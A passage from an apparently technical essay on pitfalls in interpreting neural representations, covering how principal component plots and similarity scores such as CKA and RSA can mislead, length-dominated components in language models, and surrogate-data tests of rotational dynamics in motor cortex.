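The hard feature appears on a later component as the network learns more easy features. It is on the fourth component with two easy features, the fifth with three, and the sixth with four. Lampinen and colleagues expect that a typical visualization of a network with hundreds of features would miss some of the complex ones entirely. They also tried t-SNE, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. It made the hard feature easier to see when there was one easy feature, but with four, the clusters were again hard to interpret without labels.

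The same happens when a researcher simplifies the network instead of plotting it. With only the first two components kept and the rest set to zero, one of these networks still answered the easy question perfectly, but it did no better than guessing on the hard one until at least four components were kept. Removing components from the top down instead made the network fail on the easy question first.

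A feature's variance doesn't show how well the network has learned it. The network mastered the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, and it grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard feature.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap in variance comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. When the researchers added the easy feature only after a network had mastered the hard one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

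Another part comes from the many ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For example, suppose a network has to compute whether exactly one of two inputs $X$ and $Y$ is 1, which is a simpler relative of the odd-or-even question. One network might first compute "X or Y" and "not both", and then combine them. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) then produce the same intermediate state, while (0,0) and (1,1) produce different ones. Another network might first compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X". In that network (0,0) and (1,1) produce the same state, while (0,1) and (1,0) produce different ones. Both networks always give the right answer, but no function, linear or otherwise, turns the states of one into the states of the other, because each network merges two inputs that the other keeps separate. This problem doesn't arise for the easy feature, because all the natural ways of encoding it are the same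 up to a linear map.

A regression on the final odd-or-even value misses the variance in such intermediate steps. The researchers therefore repeated it with a separate label for each of the 16 patterns that four inputs can form, so that it could capture any function of those inputs. The gap remained large when they trained both features together. With the same labels, it vanished when they trained the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

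A feature's variance also depends on factors that have little to do with difficulty. A feature present in 10% of the training examples had less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output generally had more variance than later ones.

These patterns have exceptions, so we can't simply correct for them. In ResNets, image networks with shortcut connections between layers, an object's shape accounted for the most variance even though the networks learned its colour first. The order reversed when the researchers added other objects to the images and asked for yes-or-no classifications. Some training methods combined with dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end. The correction that worked in the small network required knowing every relevant input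 pattern and controlling the order of training, and neither is possible with a finished language model.

### Same task, different states

Networks can encode a hard feature in several ways, which also affects comparisons between them. Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of features and compared them by RSA. A network trained on an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. Networks trained only on hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard features. The results were similar with other distance measures and with rank correlations.

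This is a problem for a common practice in neuroscience. Researchers often measure how well one person's or animal's recordings predict another's, and treat that figure as the ceiling on how well a model could match a brain. The networks trained on easy features would pass this test even though they could not do the hard tasks, because they matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other.

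How different can the states of two networks be if their outputs are the same? Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this for networks with two linear layers. The first layer turns the input $x$ into the state $h = W_1x$, and the second turns the state into the output $W_2h$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$ and replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output doesn't change, because

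$$W_2Q^{-1}\,QW_1x = W_2W_1x ,$$

but the state is now $Qh$, and its covariance is $QSQ^\top$ instead of $S$. In the three-feature network, let $Q$ multiply the third feature by 5. Its variance rises from 5 to 125, which is 57% of the new total. The feature that was missing from the plot is now the first component, and the network computes exactly what it did before.

Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's states for a small set of items in the shape of an elephant. They also altered the weights of a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits, until its activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still predicted the same digit as before for each image in the training set.

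Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants, and the paper gives one possible reason. Suppose small random errors disturb the weights. Up to constants, the expected loss is then

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are here the training inputs. The sum is smallest when both the states and the output weights are small, and among networks that solve the task, this fixes the states up to rotation and reflection. The training data then determine all the distances between states. Training methods that keep weights small may have a similar effect. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't, and neither does good performance on new data.

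A plot of an ordinarily trained network therefore isn't arbitrary, but how closely its shape depends on the task varies with the training, and the reader of the plot often knows little about that training. When the researchers let the weights of two networks with different functions drift without changing their outputs, the RSA score between the networks was statistically significant at some times and not at others. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* likewise reports that researchers can manipulate CKA heavily without substantially changing a network's behaviour.

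### How much variance a classifier needs

Networks trained on invented features might be unusual, so a network that does a standard task is a useful comparison. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, studied a ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 92.5% accuracy. At each of its eight blocks of layers, they projected the states onto the first few components and trained three simple classifiers on the projections. They then counted how many components each classifier needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy at that block.

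A common rule is to keep enough components for 90% of the variance, but in the second half of the network, the components needed to tell the classes apart held only 20% to 40%.

Unlike in the odd-or-even experiment, the leading components were sufficient here, and in the last three blocks two or three of them were enough. A plot of these blocks would therefore show much of what the network uses to do its task. The study is evidence that a large part of the variance can be irrelevant to a task, but not that the relevant part lies in the small components.

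Small components mattered in the earlier blocks. There, a support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries, kept improving with more components and did best with the complete states. The 90% criterion is also lenient. With ten equally common classes, a classifier could get every image of one class wrong and still reach about 90% of its best accuracy.

### A score of 0.90 with half the variance unshared

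Large components hide small ones in a plot, and they inflate similarity scores for the same reason. Suppose two systems respond to the same large set of inputs. They share one variable with a variance of 9, and each has nine private variables with a variance of 1 each. All the variables are independent. Each system has a total variance of 18, half of which is private.

Using linear CKA as defined in the first section, and dividing the products by the number of inputs, the only non-zero entry of $X^\top Y$ is the shared variance, 9. The matrix $X^\top X$ has one 9 and nine 1s on its diagonal, and so does $Y^\top Y$. Hence

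$$\text{CKA} = \frac{9^2}{\sqrt{9^2 + 9\cdot 1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2+9\cdot 1^2}} = \frac{81}{90} = 0.90 .$$

The score is high because CKA squares the variances. The shared variable has nine times the variance of a private one, so it gets 81 times the weight. RSA also gives 0.90 if the variables are normally distributed and the two tables of squared distances are compared with an ordinary correlation.

Other measures give very different numbers for the same two systems. Normalised Bures similarity, a relative of CKA that adds up variances without squaring them, gives 9/18, or 0.50. The score that Gröger and colleagues derive from the Procrustes distance is 0, because the distance left after the best rotation is as large as the second system. All of these numbers are correct, but calling the systems "90% similar" would be misleading, because they have only one variable in common out of ten.

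Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, give a general formula for this. Suppose we replace component $k$ of a dataset by random noise of the same variance, and compare the result with the original. Then

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{Bures} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

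In the example, replacing one private variable lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99, and replacing all nine lowers it to 0.90. In recordings from five experiments with monkeys, the scores closely followed these formulas.

### Raising the score on purpose

Cloos and colleagues also asked what a dataset must contain to get a high score. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their score against a brain recording. Along the way, they checked which of the recording's components the artificial data had reproduced, and whether a decoder could read the task from that data, for example whether the monkey was attending to the colour or the motion of moving dots.

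The artificial data reproduced the largest component first. When the researchers maximised CKA, the smaller components appeared only at very high scores, but with a Procrustes score they appeared much earlier. Random reference data with the same variances as the recording gave nearly the same curves, so the order depended mostly on the variances and hardly on what the neurons encoded.

A high score did not guarantee that the artificial data contained the task information. For one recording from the frontal eye field, a brain region involved in eye movements, the artificial data reached a CKA close to 1, but a decoder decoded the task from it less accurately than from the real recording. No single threshold would solve this problem. In one dataset, the score at which 90% of the task information became decodable ranged from below 0.5 to nearly 1, depending on the measure. A Procrustes score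 of 0.5 could be enough for one recording, while another required more than 0.8.

The researchers point out that the gradual adjustment may itself affect the order in which components appear. The formula for CKA doesn't depend on that adjustment, however, and neither does another of their findings. When they pushed the CKA and Procrustes scores towards different targets at once, they found that a high Procrustes score forces CKA to be high, but CKA can be high while the Procrustes score is low. A high Procrustes score is therefore better evidence that two systems match closely.

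### A single pixel that imitates a brain

The systems in these examples share at least something, but *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reports high RSA scores between networks that rely on entirely different features.

They trained one image network normally on photographs of ten kinds of object. For a second network of the same design, they added one coloured pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended only on the class. The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified every image correctly when the pixel was present, but did only about as well as guessing when it was absent.

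The researchers placed the pixels so that classes far apart in the normal network's states also had pixels far apart in the image. With this arrangement, the RSA score between the two networks on images with pixels was nearly as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's distances, and it was low for every arrangement on images without pixels.

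Networks that relied on a small patch also matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as normally trained networks did, provided the patches had the right positions.

Real photographs don't contain features arranged to imitate a particular brain, but the last experiment partly answers this objection. It used only the natural grouping of the categories, not the brain's distances. The pixels for animate things were close together, within that group the pixels for faces were close together, and so on. This was enough to match human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Texture, colour and shape in real photographs could easily follow the same grouping, since dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in nearly every respect.

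These high scores are correspondences in the first section's sense, because the distances match far better than they would with shuffled classes. But it would be a mistake to infer that the two systems have the same features. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show any published comparison has gone wrong in this way. Their results do suggest a useful check, repeating the comparison on images in which the candidate features are no longer correlated.

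### A component that measures length

In language models, the largest component often reflects something much less interesting than an easy feature. In the model mentioned in the first section, the first component held 92% of the variance at one layer and was almost purely a measure of the state vector's length. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) describes the experiment, which recorded the states of Gemma 3 4B just before it began to answer each of 85 prompts. Most of the prompts were contradictions, paradoxes and puzzles such as "This sentence is false".

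It is easy to see how length can take over. Write each state as $x_i = r_i(m + e_i)$, where $m$ is a direction that all the states share, $e_i$ is what distinguishes one prompt from another and $r_i$ is a scale factor close to the state's length. If the $e_i$ are small and average zero, centring leaves approximately

$$x_i - \bar{x} \approx (r_i - \bar{r})\,m + \bar{r}\,e_i .$$

The first term lies on a single line, and the second contains everything that depends on the content. If the lengths vary by 20% around their mean and the $e_i$ have a total spread of 6%, the line accounts for $0.04/(0.04+0.0036)$, or 92%, of the variance. A plot of these states would mostly show their order by length. Rescaling all states to length 1 removes the first term, which explains why the first component's share fell so far when Lee did this. The problem also affected a sparse autoencoder, whose features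 are supposed to be easier to interpret. Several features that seemed specific to one type of prompt correlated with length, with correlations as high as 0.91.

A few extreme states can have the same effect. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found that in both GPT-2 and LLaMa, the state at the first position of a text has a far larger norm than the others, so its plots often omit that state. If one state in 750 lies away from the others by 100 times their spread, its direction accounts for about 93% of the variance. Lee recorded only the last position of each prompt, so this can't explain Lee's result.

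*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the first component's share of the variance through the layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 65,705 states from 88 articles. The share was 5% at the input, 59% after layer 2 and about 93% after layers 3 to 5. In untrained copies of the model it never exceeded about 5%, so the dominant component is a product of training. The share was still 64% after the last layer, but the model rescales its states before it predicts the next word, and this reduced the share to 6%. The component that dominates the middle layers therefore accounts for little of the variance in the states the model computes its prediction from.

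### What rescaling mends and what it spoils

Rescaling every state to length 1 removes differences in length. This often makes sense for transformers, because most of them rescale the state in a similar way before each layer processes it. Rescaling can also help methods other than principal component analysis. *ICA Lens* (2026) used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently, and found that it often failed to reach a stable solution on raw states. With rescaled states, the number of layers that met a strict acceptance criterion rose from 2 to between 6 and 9, depending on the amount of data.

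Rescaling discards any information in the vectors' length. For example, it could remove part of the "intensity" component that Engels and colleagues found alongside their weekday and month rings.

Rescaling can also create a shape. Suppose a series of states lies on a straight line $m + tv$, where $m$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and $t$ runs from $-2$ to 2. Dividing each state by its length gives

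$$\frac{m+tv}{\sqrt{1+t^2}} = \cos\theta\; m + \sin\theta\; v, \qquad \tan\theta = t ,$$

which is an arc of a circle covering about 127 degrees. The plot now shows an arch, although the original series was straight. Anyone who finds a curve in rescaled states should therefore look at the raw states as well.

Another option is to remove the top components. This would make the hard feature visible in the odd-or-even network, but in the late blocks of the ResNet-18 it would delete the components that best distinguish the classes. A researcher can't tell from the variances which case applies, and so should first find out what the component tracks, as Lee did by correlating it with length. Removing the length component also differs from rescaling, because it leaves $r_ie_i$ in the formula above, so longer states still lie farther from the centre.

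Whitening goes furthest, dividing the data along each component by its standard deviation so that every component has a variance of 1. In the example with one shared variable and nine private ones, it lowers CKA from 0.90 to 0.10, which is a fair summary if all ten variables matter equally, but often they don't. The 64 numbers in the odd-or-even network feed into two outputs, so all but two of its dimensions have no effect on its behaviour, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. If two such networks agreed perfectly on those two dimensions and were unrelated on the other 62, CKA after whitening would be 2/64, or about 0.03.

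Whitened data also have no principal components to plot, because every direction has the same variance. The vectors for the twelve months usually span eleven dimensions after centring, and whitening them makes all the months equally far apart. With so few states, whitening removes any arrangement, real or accidental, including the ring. Whitening therefore makes sense only with a covariance estimated from many more states than there are dimensions, and even then it amplifies directions that contain only noise.

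### Does high variance mark importance?

A defender of principal component plots could argue that large components usually do matter, because a network has limited room for its signals and later layers can read a signal reliably only if it stands out from the noise. There is good evidence for this view. The ResNet-18's leading components contained its class information, and the easy feature in the odd-or-even network determined one of the two answers. Lampinen and colleagues also write that high-variance features "clearly *are* playing an important role", and they cite research in which simpler features contributed more to the decisions of networks trained on photographs.

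High variance can even make a feature more important to classifiers trained later. The researchers trained new classifiers on their networks' states, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When those predictions were strong, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature.

Variance is a poor measure of how much a feature matters, even though it seems reasonable to look at the large components first. The easy feature had about ten times the variance of the hard one, yet each determined one answer. The output weights can compensate for a difference in variance. In the three-feature network, stretching the third feature by a factor of 5 did not change the output because the next layer divided by 5. Consistent with this, Lampinen and colleagues found that flipping the hard answer took a smaller push to the state than flipping the easy one.

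Another problem in language models is that the largest component may be mostly length. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a study of compressing GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, compared the directions of highest variance with those chosen by canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the strongest correlations between two sets of data regardless of their variance. The two sets of directions were 96% different. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because strong correlation, like high variance, doesn't prove that the network uses a direction, and most of the experiments estimated the directions from only 16 text samples.

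The objection is right about the features that appear in the plot, but a feature missing from the plot may still be important. Lampinen and colleagues recommend looking for missing features by starting from a full description of what the network can do. For example, if a researcher knows that a network can tell odd sums from even ones, but sees only two clusters that mix them, they know to look at the third component.

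## Neural recordings tested against surrogate data

Neuroscientists have argued for more than a decade about a rotation in the leading components of brain recordings. While a monkey reaches for a target, the activity of its motor cortex, a brain region that controls movement, seems to rotate. In 2012 Mark Churchland and colleagues projected the states of the motor cortex onto a plane, where a state is the list of firing rates of all the recorded neurons at one moment. They found that the states turned in the same direction in every condition, or type of reach, even when the monkey reached in opposite directions. This surprised them because a reach isn't a rhythmic movement.

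The rotation bears on what motor cortex does. According to an older theory, each neuron's firing represents some feature of the movement, such as its direction or speed. Churchland and colleagues proposed instead that the neurons form a dynamical system, in which preparation sets the starting state and each later state follows from the one before. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) explain in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* that muscle activity during a reach closely matches a sum of two oscillations with fixed frequencies, which a rotating population could supply. The rotation supports this theory only if simpler explanations fail, and researchers have tried to exclude these with several kinds of surrogate data.

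### How jPCA finds a rotation

Churchland and colleagues used a method called jPCA, which searches the leading principal components for rotations. The analyst first averages each neuron's firing rate over repetitions of the same condition and rescales the rates so that the busiest neurons don't dominate. The next step is to subtract, at every moment, each neuron's average over all conditions, which leaves only the differences between conditions. PCA then reduces the population to six components. The result is a table $X$ with six rows and one column for each moment in each condition. The changes from one moment to the next form a second table, $\dot X$, and the analyst looks for the matrix $M$ that best satisfies

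$$\dot X = MX, \qquad M^\top = -M .$$

The second equation makes $M$ skew-symmetric, which allows only rotations. For any such matrix $x^\top Mx = 0$, so the change is always at right angles to the state $x$, and the state stays at a constant distance from the centre. The eigenvectors of $M$ pair up into three planes, each with its own speed of rotation, and the published plots usually show the plane with the fastest rotation.

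We can work out what this fit measures. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the least-squares solution is simply

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\sum\,(\dot x_i x_j - x_i\dot x_j)}{\sum\,(x_i^2+x_j^2)},$$

where the sums run over all moments and conditions. Apart from its sign, the numerator is twice the area that the paths sweep out around the centre in the plane of components $i$ and $j$, with clockwise and anticlockwise turns cancelling. A strong rotation therefore means that most conditions turn the same way. It can also mean only that some neurons reliably fire before others, since two neurons with the same burst at different times trace a loop when plotted against each other.

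Researchers report how much of $\dot X$ the rotation explains ($R^2$), and often divide this by the $R^2$ of a matrix that need not be skew-symmetric. A poor fit can have the same ratio as a much better one. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues, 2021), the ratio is 0.66 for both an artificial network and one of the monkeys, but rotation explains 55% of the changes in the network and only 21% in the monkey.

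jPCA picks the planes with the most rotation, so its plots will show some rotation in almost any data. The rotation score therefore needs to be compared with scores from a null model.

### Turning half the responses upside down

In *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* (2015), Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues looked for the rotation in two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets with a finger on a touchpad. The plane with the strongest rotation accounted for 61% of the variance in one person and 27% in the other, compared with an average of 28% in the monkeys. The human data had only eight conditions, while the monkey experiments had 27 to 108, so the researchers worried that jPCA might find a common rotation by chance.

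They therefore made surrogate data by picking half the conditions at random for each electrode and flipping the response during movement around its starting value. This keeps the complexity of each electrode's responses but destroys the relations between electrodes. In 300 such surrogates, rotation explained far less of the change than in the real data. This rules out the possibility that jPCA finds strong rotations in any collection of complicated curves.

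It rules out little else. Inverting the signal from one of two electrodes reverses the direction of their loop, and inverting both leaves it unchanged. If we choose at random which electrodes to invert in each condition, the loops cancel across conditions, and so does the covariance between the electrodes. This would happen in any population with a consistent order of firing, whatever the reason for the order.

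Pandarinath and colleagues also ran two narrower controls. In one they inverted every condition, and in the other they attached one condition's movement activity to another's preparatory activity, in the same way for all neurons. They expected some rotation to survive both, since the relations between electrodes during the movement stay intact. Both controls break the link between the starting state and the point in the cycle where the rotation begins.

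### A population with delays and no dynamics

Michaels and colleagues showed why a better null model was necessary. They simulated 200 neurons that had no influence on one another, following the older theory but adding realistic delays. Each neuron fired in a bell-shaped burst that was strongest for its preferred direction among 13 reaches, and the delays varied across neurons with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds. The jPCA score, which is the ratio of the rotational fit to the unrestricted one, was 0.79 for the simulated neurons and 0.77 for monkey recordings from the 2012 study, so it could not distinguish the two.

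When the researchers randomly reassigned each neuron's responses to other conditions, the rotation disappeared from both this population and a simulated dynamical system. This ordinary shuffle didn't help, because both rotations would have looked real by that standard.

Their solution was a shuffle that preserves covariance. It begins with the same random reassignment, then swaps pairs of conditions within randomly chosen neurons, keeping a swap only if it brings the covariances between neurons closer to the original ones. It stops when the new covariances are 95% similar to the originals, usually after many thousands of attempts. The surrogate differs from the original data only in which responses are assigned to which conditions, so it contains every original time course, and each neuron keeps its delay and average rate.

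Some algebra makes clear why the rotation of the delayed neurons survives this. After subtracting the average over conditions, the response of neuron $i$ is roughly

$$r_i(c,t) = b_{ic}\,f(t-\tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the neuron's delay and $b_{ic}$ the size of its response in condition $c$. For two neurons $i$ and $j$, both the covariance and the area of their loop equal $\sum_c b_{ic}b_{jc}$ multiplied by a number that depends only on the delays. Shuffling changes the sum and nothing else, so any swaps that restore the covariance also restore the loop. In the dynamical system, each condition starts at its own point in the cycle, so the responses differ in shape as well as size, and the covariance no longer determines the loop.

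The results agreed with this. Of 1,000 surrogates for the delayed neurons, 71% rotated more strongly than the original ($p = 0.71$). The figure was below 0.1% for both the dynamical system and the monkey recordings, and the monkey recordings' score was 4.1 standard deviations above the surrogate average.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the older theory, but weaker evidence against richer versions. When the simulated neurons also responded to position, acceleration and changes in acceleration, the ratio rose to 0.89 and $p$ fell to 0.09, which is still not significant. Some settings of the original simulation gave $p$ below 0.05 when the researchers required 95% similarity, but none did when they required 99%. The test can also miss a real dynamical system. If every reach started at the same point in the cycle, reassigning the conditions would make little difference,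 and the rotation would count as non-significant.

Michaels and colleagues also trained a recurrent neural network, in which units feed back into one another, to produce the velocities of the reaches. Its rotation passed the test too ($p < 0.001$). A model in which each unit encodes velocity explained 63% of the units' activity on average, although nobody had built such encoding into the network. A good fit to the older theory is therefore poor evidence against the newer one.

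### Surrogates that keep only the covariances

In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham published another method, which generates artificial data from scratch. It treats a recording as a three-way table of neurons, moments and conditions, and calculates the covariances among neurons, among moments and among conditions. It then draws random tables from the most random distribution that matches the recording's averages and these covariances. The method is called tensor maximum entropy because a tensor is a table with any number of dimensions and entropy is a measure of randomness.

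The surrogates are as smooth in time as the real recording, their neurons are as correlated, and their conditions are as similar, but they lack any further connection between neurons, time and conditions. In particular, neuron $i$ now and neuron $j$ a moment later covary exactly as much as neuron $j$ now and neuron $i$ a moment later. So on average, no neuron leads another, and the area in the jPCA formula is zero. Individual surrogates still rotate by accident, often strongly. Rotation explained 55% of the changes in the artificial network of Kalidindi and colleagues, and 27% in the median surrogate for that network.

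If a recording rotates more strongly than these surrogates, smoothness and correlation alone don't explain its rotation, but delays between neurons might. The 200 simulated neurons of Michaels and colleagues have consistent leads and lags, which the covariance-preserving shuffle keeps and tensor maximum entropy removes. Their rotation should therefore pass the tensor maximum entropy test, although it failed the shuffle test. Neither test is simply the stricter of the two, and "significant rotation" means something different in each.

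*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (Stavisky, Willett and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to recordings from two people with paralysed limbs who could still speak. The electrodes were in the hand area of motor cortex, where researchers had not previously reported speech-related activity. While the participants said ten short words, rotation explained 61% of the changes in six components in one person and 15% in the other. Only the first result was significant when compared with 1,000 surrogates.

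The rotation may still have been present in the second person. Stavisky and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker signals from his older electrodes. A decoder could still identify what he was saying, or that he was silent, 61.5% of the time, against about 9% by chance, so the recording contained information about the words. Speech may also not depend on the rotation found in the first person. The researchers note that damage to this area leaves speech intact, and they suggest that the area may only receive a copy of commands sent elsewhere.

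### The same rotation in a feedback controller

Many neuroscientists took the rotation as a sign that motor cortex generates movement patterns through its own internal connections. Kalidindi and colleagues tested this using artificial networks that controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Each network received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. The tasks included returning the arm to its place after a push and reaching for a target.

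After training, the networks' activity rotated. The researchers then trained new networks without recurrent connections, so that their activity could change over time only if the input did. These networks learned both tasks too, and their activity also rotated. In tests against tensor maximum entropy surrogates, rotation explained 43% of the changes in activity after a push ($p = 0.02$) and 46% during reaching ($p = 0.01$). A network can therefore pass the test even if it can't generate a rotation by itself.

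The rotation comes from the arm. When a joint moves, its velocity changes before its position does, so plotting one against the other gives a loop, as with a pendulum. When the networks followed a target moving at constant speed, this relation no longer held, and rotation explained only 13% of the changes. Even this very weak rotation was statistically significant, because the surrogates, which preserve the statistics of the data, rotated even less.

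The researchers found the same pattern in monkeys whose arms they pushed. Rotation explained 41% of the changes in motor cortex activity and 49% in regions that process touch and limb position. Joint movements also showed the rotation, but muscle activity showed hardly any. Because the rotation was at least as strong in sensory areas, the result counts against the idea that it is a special feature of a pattern generator in motor cortex.

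Feedback from the arm can't fully explain the rotation, because complex activity begins in motor cortex 100 to 150 milliseconds before the arm moves. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the rotation may come from internal connections, inputs or any mixture of the two. They also stress that the finding isn't trivial, since other researchers found no rotation in a neighbouring motor area during reaching, or in the hand area during grasping alone.

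### Significance that depends on the number of neurons

Muscles were hard to compare with neurons because the simulated arm had only six muscles, while each layer of the network had 500 units. Kalidindi and colleagues found that tensor maximum entropy was unreliable with fewer than about 30 signals. When they sampled only as many neurons as there were muscle or joint signals, rotations that had been significant in the full population no longer were. The sampled neurons came from the same population, so the loss of significance reflected the smaller sample size.

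For a fair comparison, the researchers drew 1,000 samples of neurons, each the same size as the set of muscle or joint signals. After a push to the simulated arm, the muscle signals rotated significantly less than equally small samples of units, while the joint signals rotated about as much ($p = 0.12$). Without matching the sample sizes, one could easily have concluded that neither rotates.

Michaels and colleagues measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 10 to 120 neurons and 2 to 20 conditions from the monkey recordings and running their own test on each subset. In general, the rotation reached significance only with more than 30 neurons and more than eight conditions. These thresholds depend on the strength of the rotation and the noise in the recording, so they don't apply to other data. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit, so the number of units is rarely a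 problem. Having too few conditions often is, since there are only seven days of the week and twelve months.

### Sequences and travelling waves

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalyzed the 2012 data, which covered 218 neurons and 108 types of reach. They sorted the neurons by the time of their peak activity, averaged over all conditions, and saw a wave of activity running down the list. The order was roughly the same in individual conditions. When they shuffled the conditions separately for each neuron, the curves in the first three principal components remained. They concluded that the rotation reflects little more than neurons firing in sequence.

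That conclusion is premature because two different rotations are involved. Shuffling a neuron's conditions can't change its average over those conditions, so any loop in the averages survives. Standard jPCA subtracts the averages first. With that subtraction, rotations appeared in the original data but only noise appeared in the shuffled data. When Lebedev and colleagues switched the subtraction off, circles appeared in the shuffled data again. The curves that survived the shuffle therefore came mostly from the averages, which Churchland and colleagues had deliberately removed.

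Lebedev and colleagues consider the subtraction arbitrary. It can be defended, though, because a loop that is identical in 108 conditions is one observation rather than 108. Their better argument is that subtraction doesn't always remove a sequence. When they delayed all the shuffled responses by 100 milliseconds in half of the conditions, as if the monkey had started later, standard jPCA returned circles.

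They also used linear regression to turn the neurons' activity into a circle and a figure of eight, and the fitted maps worked on held-out conditions. This shows that the time since the start of the movement is easy to decode from the population, and that any curve that depends on that time can therefore be produced. The result is less convincing as a criticism of jPCA. A regression from 218 neurons to a chosen curve has at least 436 adjustable weights, whereas jPCA fits a skew-symmetric matrix that has only 15 for six components, and the analyst doesn't specify a curve in advance.

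The idea of a sequence became more precise in Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*. Their wave travels down the sorted list of neurons, not necessarily across the surface of the brain. In the simplest version, every condition has the same wave but a different overall size $a_c$. Subtracting the average $\bar a$ leaves

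$$r_i(c,t) = (a_c-\bar a)\,f(t-\tau_i).$$

After the subtraction, every condition traces the same loop at its own size. Conditions with smaller waves than average start on the opposite side of the centre but turn in the same direction, because multiplying a path by a negative number rotates it half a turn without reversing its direction. A wave can therefore still produce the shared rotation.

Kuzmina and colleagues examined 59 recordings from five datasets and found that the wave model fitted all five datasets well. But sorting any set of bursts by their peaks produces a diagonal band that looks like a wave, so a fair test would sort the neurons on some trials and look for the wave in others. The model also fitted recordings without a clear rotation, including one from a neighbouring motor area during grasping, so the presence of a wave can't by itself explain why some populations rotate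 and others don't. Kuzmina and colleagues describe a wave as sufficient but not necessary for rotation.

The earlier algebra also gives reason to doubt that a wave varying only in size explains the monkey recordings. Such a wave has the same form as the delayed neurons of Michaels and colleagues, with $b_{ic} = a_c - \bar a$, so its rotation should fail their covariance-preserving test. The monkey recordings passed. Lebedev and colleagues object that shuffling can leave jPCA with mostly noise, which would make real data look special. This may affect some surrogates, but those for the delayed neurons did rotate. A wave whose timing or shape also varies between reaches remains possible, and it is harder to distinguish from a dynamical system.

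### Structure across conditions

Mechanisms that produce the same loop in one condition can differ in how activity in that condition relates to activity in others. Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021) used this difference in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* to compare two explanations of activity in the hearing region of the mouse brain. They analysed recordings of 2,343 neurons made while mice listened to 16 sounds. After a sound stopped, the neurons' combined activity followed a circular path in its first two principal components.

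In one model, each neuron had a fixed time course, and a sound changed only its size. In the other, the neurons influenced one another. Both reproduced the response to a single sound, so the circular path alone couldn't be used to choose between them. But the paths for different sounds lay in mostly separate sets of dimensions. About five components captured 80% of the variance for one sound, whereas all 16 sounds together needed about 60. Only the network model reproduced this structure. This favours interactions between neurons over the single-neuron model tested, which was linear and required each neuron's time course to be the same for every sound.

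### Choosing surrogates for a ring of months

The surrogates used for motor cortex would need changes before they could test the ring of months in a language model. Surrogates that keep the covariances between months also keep, at least on average, the inner products that determine the plot, so no ring could ever pass a test against them. Surrogates that keep only the covariances between units scatter the months at random through the same cloud, so almost any orderly ring would pass. A useful null model lies between these extremes, and the researcher has to decide which regularities to treat as uninteresting. The word counts over the whole vocabulary, discussed earlier, are one candidate.

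Tensor maximum entropy is better suited to a claim about change. Suppose someone reports that the ring turns steadily from layer to layer. The data form a three-way table of units, layers and months, provided the layers have the same number of units. Surrogates could keep the ring, the smoothness across layers and the correlations between units, while removing any consistent direction of turning. If the real states turned more than the surrogates, chance and smoothness would be poor explanations. The network might be using the turn to count months. It might instead be adding information about the surrounding words that happens to shift the states in that direction, much as the moving arm supplied the rotation in the networks without recurrent connections.

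## Permutation tests and untrained networks: how much similarity arises by chance

The simplest null model for a plot with labelled points is that the labels are unrelated to the states. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the labels among the states and measures how often the shuffled labels match the external structure as well as the real ones do. It makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud of points, because shuffling changes only which label goes with which state.

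The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score for the match, such as CKA, and compute it for the real pairing. Call the result $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each state is paired with a random item, and compute the score again in exactly the same way.
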